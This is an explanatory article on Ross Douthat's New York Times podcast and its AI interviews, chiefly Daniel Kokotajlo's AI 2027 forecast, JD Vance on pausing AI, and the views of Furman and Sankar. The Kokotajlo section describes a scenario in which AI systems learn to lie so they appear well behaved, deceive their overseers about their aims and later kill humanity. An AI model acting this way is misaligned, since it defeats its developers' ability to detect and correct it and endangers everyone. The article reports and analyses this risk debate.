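# Interesting Times with Ross Douthat and its interviews about artificial intelligence

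## The programme, its guests and its reception

*Interesting Times with Ross Douthat* was a weekly interview podcast from the opinion section of The New York Times. It ran under that name from April 2025 to August 2026. Douthat, a conservative columnist at the paper, usually questioned a single guest for about an hour, and the Times published an edited transcript. Most guests discussed American politics, religion or foreign affairs, but Douthat repeatedly returned to artificial intelligence. His guests on the subject included a forecaster who expected AI to take over AI research within a few years, the chief executive of a leading AI company and the vice president of the United States.

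The New York Times launched the programme in the existing feed of *Matter of Opinion*, a Friday round table that Douthat had hosted with his colleagues Michelle Cottle and Carlos Lozada. A three-minute trailer in early April 2025 promised to "map the new world order" every Thursday. The trailer's description mentioned AI only as a cultural matter, in a question about what would happen to films and books in an age dominated by AI. Douthat later discussed jobs, arms races and the survival of the species with his guests.

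By 21 May 2026, The New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat* (2025) had 68 episodes totalling roughly 65 hours, with a median length of 59 minutes. That is long for a broadcast interview, and it left time for second and third follow-up questions. The format was weaker on technical subjects. With one guest and no second expert, only Douthat, a generalist, could challenge claims about what AI systems could do.

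Douthat's background explains some of his questions. He joined the Times as a columnist in April 2009 after working as a senior editor at The Atlantic, according to *Ross Douthat*, a profile by the Institute for Human Ecology, the Catholic research institute where he is a media fellow. His books include a history of American religion, a memoir of illness and *The Decadent Society* (2020), in which he argues that rich countries have slid into stagnation and repetition. He is a practising Catholic, and in *Believe* (2025) he argues for religious faith in general.

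### The Andreessen interview

Douthat held the first of the AI conversations in January 2025, while the feed was still called *Matter of Opinion*. His guest was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the interview was titled "How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms". Andreessen had supported Democrats for years before endorsing Donald Trump in 2024. He was speaking for what people had begun to call the tech right, the technology investors and executives who moved toward Trump and the Republican Party around that time. The label is loose and covers people who disagree about AI. Elon Musk, who also belongs to the group, has warned for a decade that AI could be catastrophic, while Andreessen regards most such warnings as a pretext for regulation.

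Andreessen gave AI policy as one of his reasons for switching. He told Douthat that he and his business partner had gone to Washington in May 2024, where senior White House staff told them the administration meant to confine AI to two or three large companies under close government control. By his account, start-ups would have no place in the industry, and people would no longer be able to write code and release it freely on the internet.

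This is one participant's memory of a private meeting, and his firm makes its money by investing in start-ups. The Biden administration's public measures were much milder. Its executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but did not cap the number of developers. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against immediate restrictions on "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Officials may well have said something more sweeping in private, or talked loosely about where the industry was heading. Either way, the story mattered politically because it gave investors a reason to see AI safety policy as a threat to their business. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office.

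### The AI episodes

Readers need two more terms to follow the later interviews. *Superintelligence* means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A program that plays unbeatable chess or proves theorems no mathematician could does not qualify unless it has a similar lead in nearly all other intellectual tasks.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, and keep doing so as it grows more capable. This is difficult because developers do not write a modern system's aims into it directly. They train it by repeatedly adjusting it toward behaviour that scores well, and it may learn to score well without acquiring the aim they intended. For example, a model rewarded for answers that people rate highly may learn to flatter them. Developers can usually retrain a weak system when they notice such a problem, but it is much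 less clear whether they could correct a superintelligent one. Much of the argument about AI risk is therefore about whether superintelligence or a dependable method of alignment will come first.

The table below lists the main dated episodes from Douthat's time as host, plus the Andreessen interview. The spring 2026 dates come from the show notes of The New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat* (2026).

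| Date | Guest | Place of AI in the episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 January 2025 | Marc Andreessen, investor | Part: Biden-era AI policy |
| 15 May 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster and former OpenAI researcher | Whole episode |
| 21 May 2025 | JD Vance, US vice president | Part |
| 26 June 2025 | Peter Thiel, investor | Part |
| 12 February 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Whole episode |
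| 12 March 2026 | Chris Hayes, left-leaning television host | Roughly the last 20 minutes |
| 30 April 2026 | Andrew Miller, writer on transport | Self-driving cars |
| 14 May 2026 | Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | Whole episode: China and the US |
| 21 May 2026 | Jennifer Frey, philosopher | Part: the humanities in an age of AI |
| 28 May 2026 | Christian Brose, president of the arms maker Anduril | Autonomous weapons |

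Douthat also interviewed Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, about AI and the economy; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data and defence company Palantir; and Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and essayist who opposes AI on religious grounds.

The episodes are easier to find by guest than by title, because the Times retitled some of them. The Kokotajlo interview has circulated as both "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" and "An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse", and the Thiel interview as both "Peter Thiel and the Antichrist" and "A Mind-Bending Conversation With Peter Thiel".

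Leaving out Andreessen, the list comes to twelve interviews. The New York Times had 78 episodes in the feed on 30 July 2026, two weeks before Douthat's last, so AI was a substantial topic in about one episode in seven, and perhaps more, since it also came up in conversations about other things. The proportion was higher toward the end. Between 22 January and 5 June 2026 the programme released twenty full interviews of its own, and six of them appear in the table, though only Amodei's and Chan's were about AI throughout. *Interesting Times* was a politics and culture programme that often covered AI, which is probably why its AI guests reached listeners who would never have subscribed to a technology podcast.

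### Reception

Reviewers mostly judged the programme as political journalism. The warmest assessment came from Slate, which profiled Douthat in October 2025 under a headline calling him "the one conservative liberals will actually listen to". The magazine argued that he gave liberal listeners a line of communication to a right they otherwise met only as an enemy, and that he found and probed his points of disagreement with guests without letting the conversation become a fight.

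Meyer (2026) criticised that profile in *Don't Believe the Ross Douthat Hype*, an essay for the left-wing magazine The Nation. By his count, 83 percent of the guests were men and 83 percent were right-wing, on a programme that had introduced itself as a map of the new political order. He does not say how he classified the guests, which matters more for their politics than for their gender.

Eleven of the twelve guests in the AI interviews were men, an even more lopsided ratio than the one he complained of in his count. They were more politically mixed than the programme's guests as a whole. Furman served in a Democratic White House, Hayes argued a left-wing case against AI, and Kokotajlo, Amodei and Chan did not appear as partisans of either side.

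Meyer's larger complaint is about Douthat's method of interviewing in good faith, taking a guest's stated reasons as the real ones and testing whether they held together. Meyer thinks this fails when the guest is acting in bad faith, because the questions that would expose him are about money and conduct, and Douthat did not ask them. He did not raise with Steve Bannon the fraud case over his border-wall fundraising, or ask the activist Christopher Rufo about his financial backers. Meyer writes that Douthat mostly let Andreessen caricature young employees as "America-hating communists" without challenge, and barely discussed the heavy investment in defence technology by Andreessen's firm.

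Some of the evidence is weaker than Meyer suggests. When Jeremy Carl, who writes about what he calls anti-white discrimination, said that "visual differences" made immigrants harder to assimilate, Douthat asked whether he meant clothes. Meyer takes the question as a sign of credulity, but Douthat could just as easily have been trying to get Carl to say plainly what he had put in a euphemism.

The point about interests still applies to AI. Thiel, Sankar, Amodei and Brose all had large financial stakes in the technology they came to discuss, as Andreessen had before them. Those stakes were well known, since in most cases they were the reason for the invitation. An hour of courteous questioning is poorly suited to testing claims that rest on private knowledge, such as Andreessen's account of his White House meeting or an executive's sense of what his company's next model will do. A host can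 ask whether such a claim is plausible or consistent with the guest's other views, but he can't check it, and a listener who likes the guest may not notice that it hasn't been checked.

Douthat rarely replied to critics. The journalist Seth Harp said in February 2026 that Douthat had recorded a foreign policy debate with him and then shelved it because he lost. Douthat answered that the schedule was too full and that the episode was no longer timely. The footage never aired, so readers cannot tell which account is right. Even Meyer concedes that Douthat seems to be earnestly trying to understand the people he talks to.

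Criticism of the AI episodes specifically is harder to find. The Thiel interview drew the most attention, much of it for Thiel's hesitation when Douthat asked whether he wanted the human race to endure. Two weeks after it appeared, Douthat discussed it on The Dispatch's *Apocalypse Now* (2025), an episode of the conservative writer Jonah Goldberg's podcast. They also discussed the Antichrist and "performative apocalypticism". The harshest verdict on his departure, National Memo's *The Debased Condition Of 'Conservative' Commentary Is Everybody's Problem* (2026), called his essays lightweight and predictable and at times short on logic and fact. It was about his column, and how a writer argues in 800 words is a poor guide to how he interviews.

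### Douthat's departure

On 28 July 2026 CBS News announced that Douthat would join its television newsmagazine "60 Minutes" in September. Seitz (2026), in *60 Minutes Hires Ross Douthat, Sebastian Junger After Mass Exodus*, reported that Douthat was one of several new hires after a wave of departures among the programme's longtime correspondents. His last Times column ran on 8 August, and his last episode as host, on 13 August, was with Bryan Johnson, a technology entrepreneur who has organised his life around trying not to die. Two weeks later the feed carried an exit conversation of more than an hour from "The Ezra Klein Show", in which Klein, a fellow columnist, and Douthat discussed Douthat's 17 years at the paper and the early days of political blogging, where both had started.

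On 13 September, Douthat closed the "60 Minutes" season premiere with a short commentary on AI, which AV Club's *Ross Douthat gets the Andy Rooney spot in first episode* (2026) drily summed up as "a couple of fun facts about AI". Rooney was the humorist who ended the broadcast for some three decades. In October, Douthat added a weekly column at The Free Press, an opinion and news site. Katz (2026) noted in *Ross Douthat Joins The Free Press as Weekly Columnist* that the site's founder, Bari Weiss, is also editor-in-chief of CBS News and had recruited him to the network.

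After Douthat left, the Times dropped his name from the podcast's title and, following a short break, resumed the show on 10 September with rotating guest hosts while it prepared a relaunch. Nine new episodes of The New York Times' *Interesting Times* (2026) had appeared by 19 November, and AI was the main subject or a large part of three. Spencer Klavan of the Claremont Review of Books interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose warnings about superintelligence more than a decade ago helped start the debate. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and, a week later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. As of 19 November, the Times was still using guest hosts and had not named a permanent successor.

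## Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast and JD Vance on pausing AI

On 15 May 2025 Douthat published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expected superintelligence within about three years. Six days later he published one with Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read Kokotajlo's forecast. Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know.

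Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years. He told Douthat that the scenario was a best guess, not a recommendation, and that he had already moved his own estimate back to "more like 2028".

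### From automated coding to superintelligence

Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, took Kokotajlo through the scenario in order. It starts with agents, AI systems that work on a task alone for minutes or hours. Much like a remote employee, they browse the web and write, run and correct code. Companies were already building them by making models bigger and training them longer with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. In the scenario, agents take over the job of software engineer in early 2027. Kokotajlo expected coding to be automated early because the companies were concentrating on it. He said most other jobs would still be safe, and agreed when Douthat added "for 18 months."

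AI research depends on coding, so it speeds up once AI systems write the code. The companies then hand over the rest of the research to AI. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the leading American company reaches this point in the third quarter of 2027. He described a corporation within a corporation, made up of AI systems that manage one another and share results while the human staff watch the numbers rise. He thought the move from systems not very different from those of 2025 to superintelligence could take a year or less. He gave dates for these steps but no probabilities.

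The argument works only if each gain in AI ability speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. If new ideas get harder to find, or if a shortage of chips for experiments holds researchers back more than a shortage of programmers, automation might give one large boost and then level off. Douthat didn't press this point and concentrated on the later steps, which involve factories, voters and governments.

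Kokotajlo expected the economy to boom while people lost their jobs, because firms that replaced workers with AI would cut their costs, lowering prices and raising output. Douthat pointed out that in the usual account, displaced workers find new jobs, often better paid. Kokotajlo replied that an AI with the full range of human abilities could do the new jobs too. He imagined people protesting, and companies and governments buying them off with handouts. Plumbers and electricians would lose their jobs after programmers did, because superintelligent systems would design robots to do the work and learn more from each real-world trial than human engineers do.

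### Deception and the two endings

The most alarming part of the scenario is that the systems have aims their makers never intended, and nobody can tell. A system picks up its aims in training. Kokotajlo compared such a system to a call-centre worker who seems to want to solve your problem but mostly wants to do well on whatever determines his pay.

In AI 2027, developers grade their AI systems on how impressive their research is and add some honesty training. They can only penalise the lies they catch, so a system can score well by lying carefully. It ends up trying to succeed at research, cooperate with copies of itself and appear well behaved.

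Douthat asked whether this was the same as hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up. Kokotajlo said most hallucinations were simple mistakes. He called a false statement a lie only when there was evidence that the model knew it was false, and he said models were already telling such lies in 2025. He considered this good news because it gave the companies a couple of years to find a real fix.

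The scenario splits in the third quarter of 2027, when researchers at the leading company find signs of deception by its AI systems. If the company chooses a quick fix, the signs disappear but the systems keep the wrong aims. Governments see no problem and, afraid of falling behind each other, put the systems in charge of more of the economy and the military. Once the systems have enough physical power to stop pretending, they kill everyone, because people are in the way of their plans to expand research and construction into space.

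If the company chooses the slower, more thorough fix, the systems stay aligned with the companies and governments that run them. Goods are plentiful and almost nobody works. Kokotajlo was worried about this ending too. Even dictators now have to treat their people tolerably because they need them for wealth and soldiers, but a ruler with a robot army and an automated economy wouldn't have to. He expected one to three "armies" of superintelligences, which something like an oligarchy would control by default, though he thought Congress could in principle oversee them as it oversees the US Army.

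### Douthat's objections

Douthat doubted Kokotajlo's timeline more than the outcome he predicted. A superintelligence might design a perfect factory for robot plumbers, Douthat said, but someone would still have to find the land, get it zoned and arrange the suppliers, which he guessed would take five to ten years. Kokotajlo pointed out that American car makers had converted to building bombers within a couple of years in the Second World War, and he thought superintelligent planners could turn car plants into robot factories in perhaps six months to a year. In AI 2027, the government creates special economic zones with no red tape to make this possible.

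His reply depends more on politics than on engineering. The factories get built quickly only if the president removes obstacles, which he does because AI advisers promise him a transformed economy in one year while China is racing to do the same. The wartime comparison is weaker than it looks because Americans converted their factories after an attack and with public support, whereas Douthat pictured crowds of plumbers outside the zones protesting against their own replacement.

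Douthat also suspected that many people would keep the human plumber if the robot was only slightly better, just as he would still hire a human research assistant. He said that an AI that sold Coca-Cola a little better than an advertising agency would not thereby control a democracy. Kokotajlo agreed that the power a skill brings has to be judged case by case. But he thought a slower takeover would help little if the AI systems spent all five years convincing the White House that everything was going well.

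That is right if the deception is perfect, but if it isn't, delay helps more than Kokotajlo allowed. While the systems still need human workers and suppliers, people can switch them off, and researchers have more chances to catch them lying. But someone would have to use that time, and Douthat was pessimistic about that. He said governments rarely regulate against a danger they haven't experienced, and wondered whether it might take a smaller AI disaster to make them act. Kokotajlo agreed about governments, but said that once an AI takeover had happened, it would be too late to learn from it.

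Douthat thought a conscious AI would be more likely to form its own idea of its destiny and act on it. Kokotajlo answered that if consciousness means being able to reflect on how one might be wrong, companies will train it into their systems because difficult tasks require it.

At the end of the interview, Douthat asked what purpose people would have in a world without work. Kokotajlo said he would teach his children wisdom and virtue, which are good in themselves, and admitted he had thought about this less than the rest. Douthat suggested a future like "Star Trek", in which people have conquered scarcity and command a ship that explores space. Kokotajlo liked the idea, but said AI systems would do all the planning and designing, and people who tried to help would only mess things up.

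### The forecast by late 2026

Later in 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his estimate back again, to around 2030. That December he and his colleagues published a revised model that put fully automated coding several years later than the scenario had.

Progress since then has been faster than those revisions suggested. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, shortly before AI 2027 came out. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR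 had tested on coding and optimisation.

The feedback loop at the centre of the scenario has also begun. Earlier in November, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

METR's results do not show that models can fully automate work, because its longest tasks have answers that a computer can check, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the important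 findings.

The complete automation of AI research, superintelligence, the robot economy and the takeover therefore all remain forecasts. The scenario places automated coding and automated research in 2027. Its claim about hidden aims is the hardest to check, because a system that successfully deceived its makers would look like one that was behaving well.

### Vance in Rome

Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome the day after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV, whom Vance had just met. They spent less than ten minutes of the 66-minute conversation on AI and most of it on immigration, the courts and trade. Three months earlier, Vance had told a summit in Paris that the United States would lead in AI and resist heavy regulation. Soliman (2025), in *JD Vance Unveils America’s AI Doctrine*, described this position as aggressively pro-growth.

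Vance was optimistic about jobs. In Metacast's transcript of the episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, he recalled predictions that cash machines would throw bank tellers out of work. He said the country now had more tellers than when the machines arrived, and that they did more productive work. Truck drivers, he suggested, might likewise spend less time staring at a motorway and more on the last mile of a delivery. Douthat remarked that this assumed a relatively slow pace of change, and Vance agreed.

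The teller example is a poor guide to the case Kokotajlo had described. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired tellers for the work the machines couldn't do. But the number of tellers has fallen sharply since about 2010, as customers switched to online banking. An AI that could also do the new work would leave displaced workers with no obvious jobs to move to.

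Vance was much more worried about "pretty much everything non-economic". He said young people were already dating less, and he feared that millions of teenagers would become attached to chatbots designed to keep them hooked and then find real people, who have wants and needs of their own, unsatisfying. He also imagined bank accounts that nobody could secure and AI-driven interference with satellites.

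Vance then said he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on" but hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat asked whether the government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be slipping out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because the United States might pause while China carried on, and Americans might then be "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He then said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI but the Church was, and that he prayed Pope Leo would take it up.

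Douthat had asked about the government's ability to stop AI development, but Vance finished by talking about someone else's moral authority. Douthat then changed the subject. He could have asked what evidence of danger would be enough, or whether anyone in the administration had discussed a pause with Beijing.

Writers on AI safety disagreed about the exchange. Some thought AI 2027 had failed, since the vice president had read it and still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others were encouraged that he hadn't dismissed the idea. Washington had spent a decade treating new technology as a contest with China, so "I don't know" was a concession. The hopeful reading was reasonable in May 2025, but Vance's later remarks have weakened it.

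### The arms-race argument

Vance's worry is a form of the arms-race argument, the claim that one country cannot slow AI development because a rival, usually China, would not. Kokotajlo had made a version of this argument. He said that if one country locked its superintelligences away while the other used them in its factories and armed forces, the second would dominate completely after a year or so and might be able to shoot down the first country's nuclear missiles.

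The argument assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. Americans can end up living under Chinese-run AI only if the Chinese government is able to run it. In the worse ending of AI 2027, neither government can control its AI, and the people of both countries die. So even if two people agree entirely about China, one who expects alignment to work in time has this reason to race, while one who expects it to fail does not.

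Whether a pause makes sense also depends on the size of the American lead. In an interview that The Blaze reported, Vance put the United States "probably 12 months, maybe two years ahead" in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. A country with that lead could stop for a few months to fix a safety problem and still be in front. Vance drew the opposite conclusion. He said six months was a lifetime in AI and a lost lead might never come back. His estimate is a decent argument for a short pause but a poor argument for a long one by one country alone.

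If the US and China would each keep racing even knowing the other had stopped, a promise to pause would mean little without penalties. If each would prefer that both stop, and races only because it suspects the other of cheating, they mainly need a way to check that both have stopped. Vance's answer sounded more like the second case, because he doubted whether China would stop too.

In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed his proposal that the United States, China and other countries act together to stop superintelligence (Bateman and Soares, 2025). Advocates of such an agreement think governments could verify it because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors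 could count the chips and check what they were running.

This would work less well over time because, as methods improve, developers need fewer chips to build equally capable AI, so the limits would have to keep tightening. Inspectors would also need access to data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. Verification might still provide several more years, about as much time as Kokotajlo wished the companies had.

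The politics have been less promising than the engineering. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms-control agreement on AI and described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The journalist Robert Wright told Rozenshtein on a Lawfare podcast that the idea of a race with China was self-defeating. Peter Thiel, Douthat's guest a month after Vance, feared global regulation itself.

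On 14 May 2026, Douthat discussed China's side of the question with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who studies Chinese industrial policy. The New York Times titled the episode "China's Not the Problem. We Are." China's view of AI matters to Vance's answer because the arms-race argument usually rests on the assumption that Beijing has the same goal as Washington. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is largely about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. A government with that priority might give up a race to superintelligence more readily than Vance feared, though the same chips and engineers serve both purposes, and its priorities could change.

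### Vance and Leo XIV since the interview

By 2026 Douthat was treating AI as an election issue. On 12 March he asked the television host Chris Hayes whether Democrats were ready for the politics of AI. They discussed what the show notes called "A Leftist case against A.I." and then whether AI would define the 2028 election. An objection from the left need not depend on most of Kokotajlo's forecast. If employers can replace even part of their staff, workers lose bargaining power to the owners of the AI systems, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

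Leo did much of what Vance had prayed for. On 25 May 2026 he presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a long teaching letter on AI. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reported his warning that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power and weakens truth. He said that AI "needs to be disarmed", and *‘AI needs to be disarmed’* (2026) explained that he meant keeping it from dominating humanity without rejecting the technology. He also recalled the Church's support for nuclear disarmament, according to Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026).

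Vance had read only "bits and pieces" of the encyclical but found them "very profound", America Magazine (2026) reported. He added that moral principles never change but their application does, and National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance* (2026) led with that remark. This distinction let him praise the encyclical without accepting disarmament as a policy. Douthat interviewed him again in June, in *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*, mostly about the Iran war and Vance's new book on his faith. Vance said Pope Leo's job was to preach the Gospel and his own was to balance competing interests. Douthat did not ask about AI, although the encyclical was only weeks old and his question about a pause was still open.

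The question came up again in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Asked about such calls, Vance told reporters that Americans shouldn't be scared, and that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" seemed to him a bit of a Trojan horse (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). President Trump went further and called the recent concerns a hoax (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, 2026).

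Vance's suspicion has some basis, since large companies can sometimes survive rules that would ruin a small competitor. But he gave Douthat a different argument. In Rome, he cited China as the obstacle to a pause. By September, he also questioned the motives of the American companies asking for one. Neither objection bears on whether the danger is real. In the Salon article *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) called the vice president's manner a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans might copy.

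Vance has changed his tone most on jobs. On 1 December 2026, weeks after Republicans lost both houses of Congress and eighteen months after he told Douthat about the bank tellers, he spoke at Samford University in Alabama. ABC News' *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) reported that he urged his party to address economic insecurity. Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026), a Russian report of the speech, said he warned that AI could leave Americans as wage slaves in their own country. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reported that he also accused the makers of nearly every major model of building secular, progressive views into its answers.

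## Jason Furman, Shyam Sankar and Dario Amodei on the AI industry

Vance's warning about wage slaves resembled one that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had given Douthat in February 2026. Amodei feared that AI would take over office work faster than people could adapt. Douthat had heard calmer views the previous autumn from the economist Jason Furman, who discussed whether the industry's enormous spending was a bubble, and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who dismissed most talk of superintelligence as wishful thinking.

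### Furman and the AI bubble

Commentators were already quoting one of Furman's statistics when he came on the programme on 23 October 2025. Investment in information processing equipment and software, which includes the contents of data centres, made up about 4 percent of the US economy but 92 percent of its growth in the first half of 2025. The rest of the economy had barely grown, and many people concluded that AI was keeping the country out of recession. Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy* cited Furman's figure. Douthat asked whether there was anything solid behind the boom. Furman (2025), in *Is the A.I. Boom Just Vibes?*, answered that it was hard to put a number on it, but "there's something enormous going on here."

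A product's share of economic growth can overstate its contribution. Suppose an economy grows by $1 in a year and purchases of computers rise by 92 cents. The increase equals 92 percent of growth. But if three-quarters of those computers came from abroad, 69 cents paid for foreign production, which statisticians subtract as imports, and computers added only 23 cents to what the country produced. The share also doesn't account for what would have happened without the boom. Furman pointed out in 2025 that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and he guessed that the extra growth in other industries might have made up about half of the loss.

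A year later, in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data centre buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent on net by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Shareholders had also spent more because the stock market boom made them richer, which brought the combined effect to about 0.6 percent. These are total additions to GDP since mid-2024, so they don't contradict the 92 percent figure. They exclude any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thought were "debatable and not large". Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute likewise doubted that AI investment alone had prevented a recession, and thought stock market wealth had done more to support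 spending.

A boom becomes a bubble when people pay far more for assets than the eventual profits can justify, usually because they expect to resell them at a higher price. This can happen even when the technology is good. Investors in the 1990s were right that the internet would change commerce, but many still lost most of their money. In a later Bloomberg interview, Furman worried more that investors had overpaid for AI than that the technology would disappoint. Gizmodo's *The Most Worrying Bits From Bloomberg’s Worrisome AI Bubble Q&A* counted 14 uses of "worry" and its variants in that interview, against one in his conversation with Douthat.

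The AI buildout already takes about 2.5 percent of GDP, a larger share than the telecoms boom took in the late 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projected that it would average about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than canals, railways or motorways took at their height. He also found that the capital spending of five large technology companies was set to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans, which spread the risk to lenders and make it harder to see.

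The damage from a bust depends partly on who bears the losses. The dot-com crash of 2000 led to a mild recession because shareholders took most of the losses, while the housing crash did far more damage because banks and households had borrowed heavily. In Furman's simulation, an end to both the data centre boom and the AI stock gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second, without causing a recession. The effect is smaller because much of the lost spending would have gone to imports. He cautioned that this was one model and that it treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse. That assumption may not hold if lenders panic.

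The case against a bubble has become stronger since the interview, because AI companies have found customers. Despite its title, The Ringer's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026) featured its host, Derek Thompson, saying that the rise of AI agents was changing his mind, after he had been sure in 2025 that AI was a bubble. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. But spending has grown too, and Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculated that the five largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with that spending. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit* focused on the narrower risk that capital markets might not be able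 to keep financing OpenAI.

### Sankar on Palantir and military AI

On 30 October 2025, a week after the Furman interview, Douthat interviewed Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which Peter Thiel co-founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *What Palantir Sees*, Douthat (2025) first asked what the company does, and Sankar described more mundane work than its reputation suggests. A manufacturer keeps its designs, production records, stock and orders in separate systems, and Palantir's software joins them up so that managers can make decisions using all the data at once. About half of Palantir's business is commercial.

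Armies use the software in much the same way. Sankar described the "kill chain", the military term for the steps between detecting a target and striking it. If satellite images suggest that the Houthis in Yemen are about to fire a missile at an American destroyer, officers check other sources to rule out a decoy, decide whether the target is worth hitting, get a lawyer's approval, choose a weapon, and send a drone after the strike to see whether it worked. Palantir's software helps them do this faster than the enemy can.

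Douthat spent more time on immigration. Palantir has a contract of about $30 million to build a platform for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Sankar said officers used to search about 20 government systems by hand to find, for example, the address someone gave at the border or on a benefits application. He said Palantir doesn't collect the data and has worked with ICE since the Obama administration.

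Douthat replied that he found some comfort in the government's inability to keep up with all its data. Sankar asked whether he felt safer because the institutions meant to protect him were "structurally incompetent", and Douthat said that he sometimes might. Sankar preferred competent agencies under strong oversight. He said that Palantir's software is designed to help overseers catch misuse. As an example of misuse being caught, he cited government employees who had looked up the passport files of Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. They lost their jobs after the passport system, which Palantir hadn't built, logged their searches.

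The example covers only abuse by an employee who breaks the rules, which a log exposes. A log does little to stop a department whose leaders want the data used that way. Douthat made this point when he said Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, could largely decide whether her department tracked abuses. Sankar called this "a little bit of a nihilistic view" and said the law required oversight.

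Sankar was less clear about when Palantir itself should refuse work. The company's British head had declined to help build a national digital ID because voters hadn't had a say on it. Sankar said Americans had voted for what ICE was doing. Douthat noted that this made Palantir the judge of which policies had a democratic mandate. When he asked about building an ID system for Saudi Arabia, Sankar left the question to his chief executive, Alex Karp.

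In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned Sankar and three other technology executives as lieutenant colonels. His family had fled violence in Nigeria when he was a child, and he described the commission as a way of repaying the United States. He said he worked on recruitment and training, not on anything Palantir sold, and that the Army decided what counted as a conflict of interest.

Sankar doubted that weapons would soon operate without people. He compared AI to an Iron Man suit for the soldier, and said fighter pilots had relied on radar and self-guiding missiles since the 1970s. When Douthat asked why the suit needed a person inside it, Sankar said that military doctrine would always keep a human "on the loop". Douthat then spoke of keeping a human "in the loop", which is a different safeguard. A person in the loop must approve each strike, while a person on the loop watches and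 can step in. Watching offers little protection if the machines act faster than anyone can follow. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

Sankar was even more sceptical of superintelligence. He said secular people in Silicon Valley were using it to fill a "God-shaped hole", and that AI companies used frightening predictions to raise money. He had seen AI give nurses more time with patients and factory workers more time to make parts. Douthat said he was tempted to agree but suggested that Palantir had its own reason to believe the moral stakes were limited. Sankar answered that he based his view on building these systems every day. His experience is good evidence about how AI was being used in 2025, but weaker evidence about what much more capable models could do. METR has since measured faster progress, which makes it harder to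 share his confidence that there was no "cliff" ahead.

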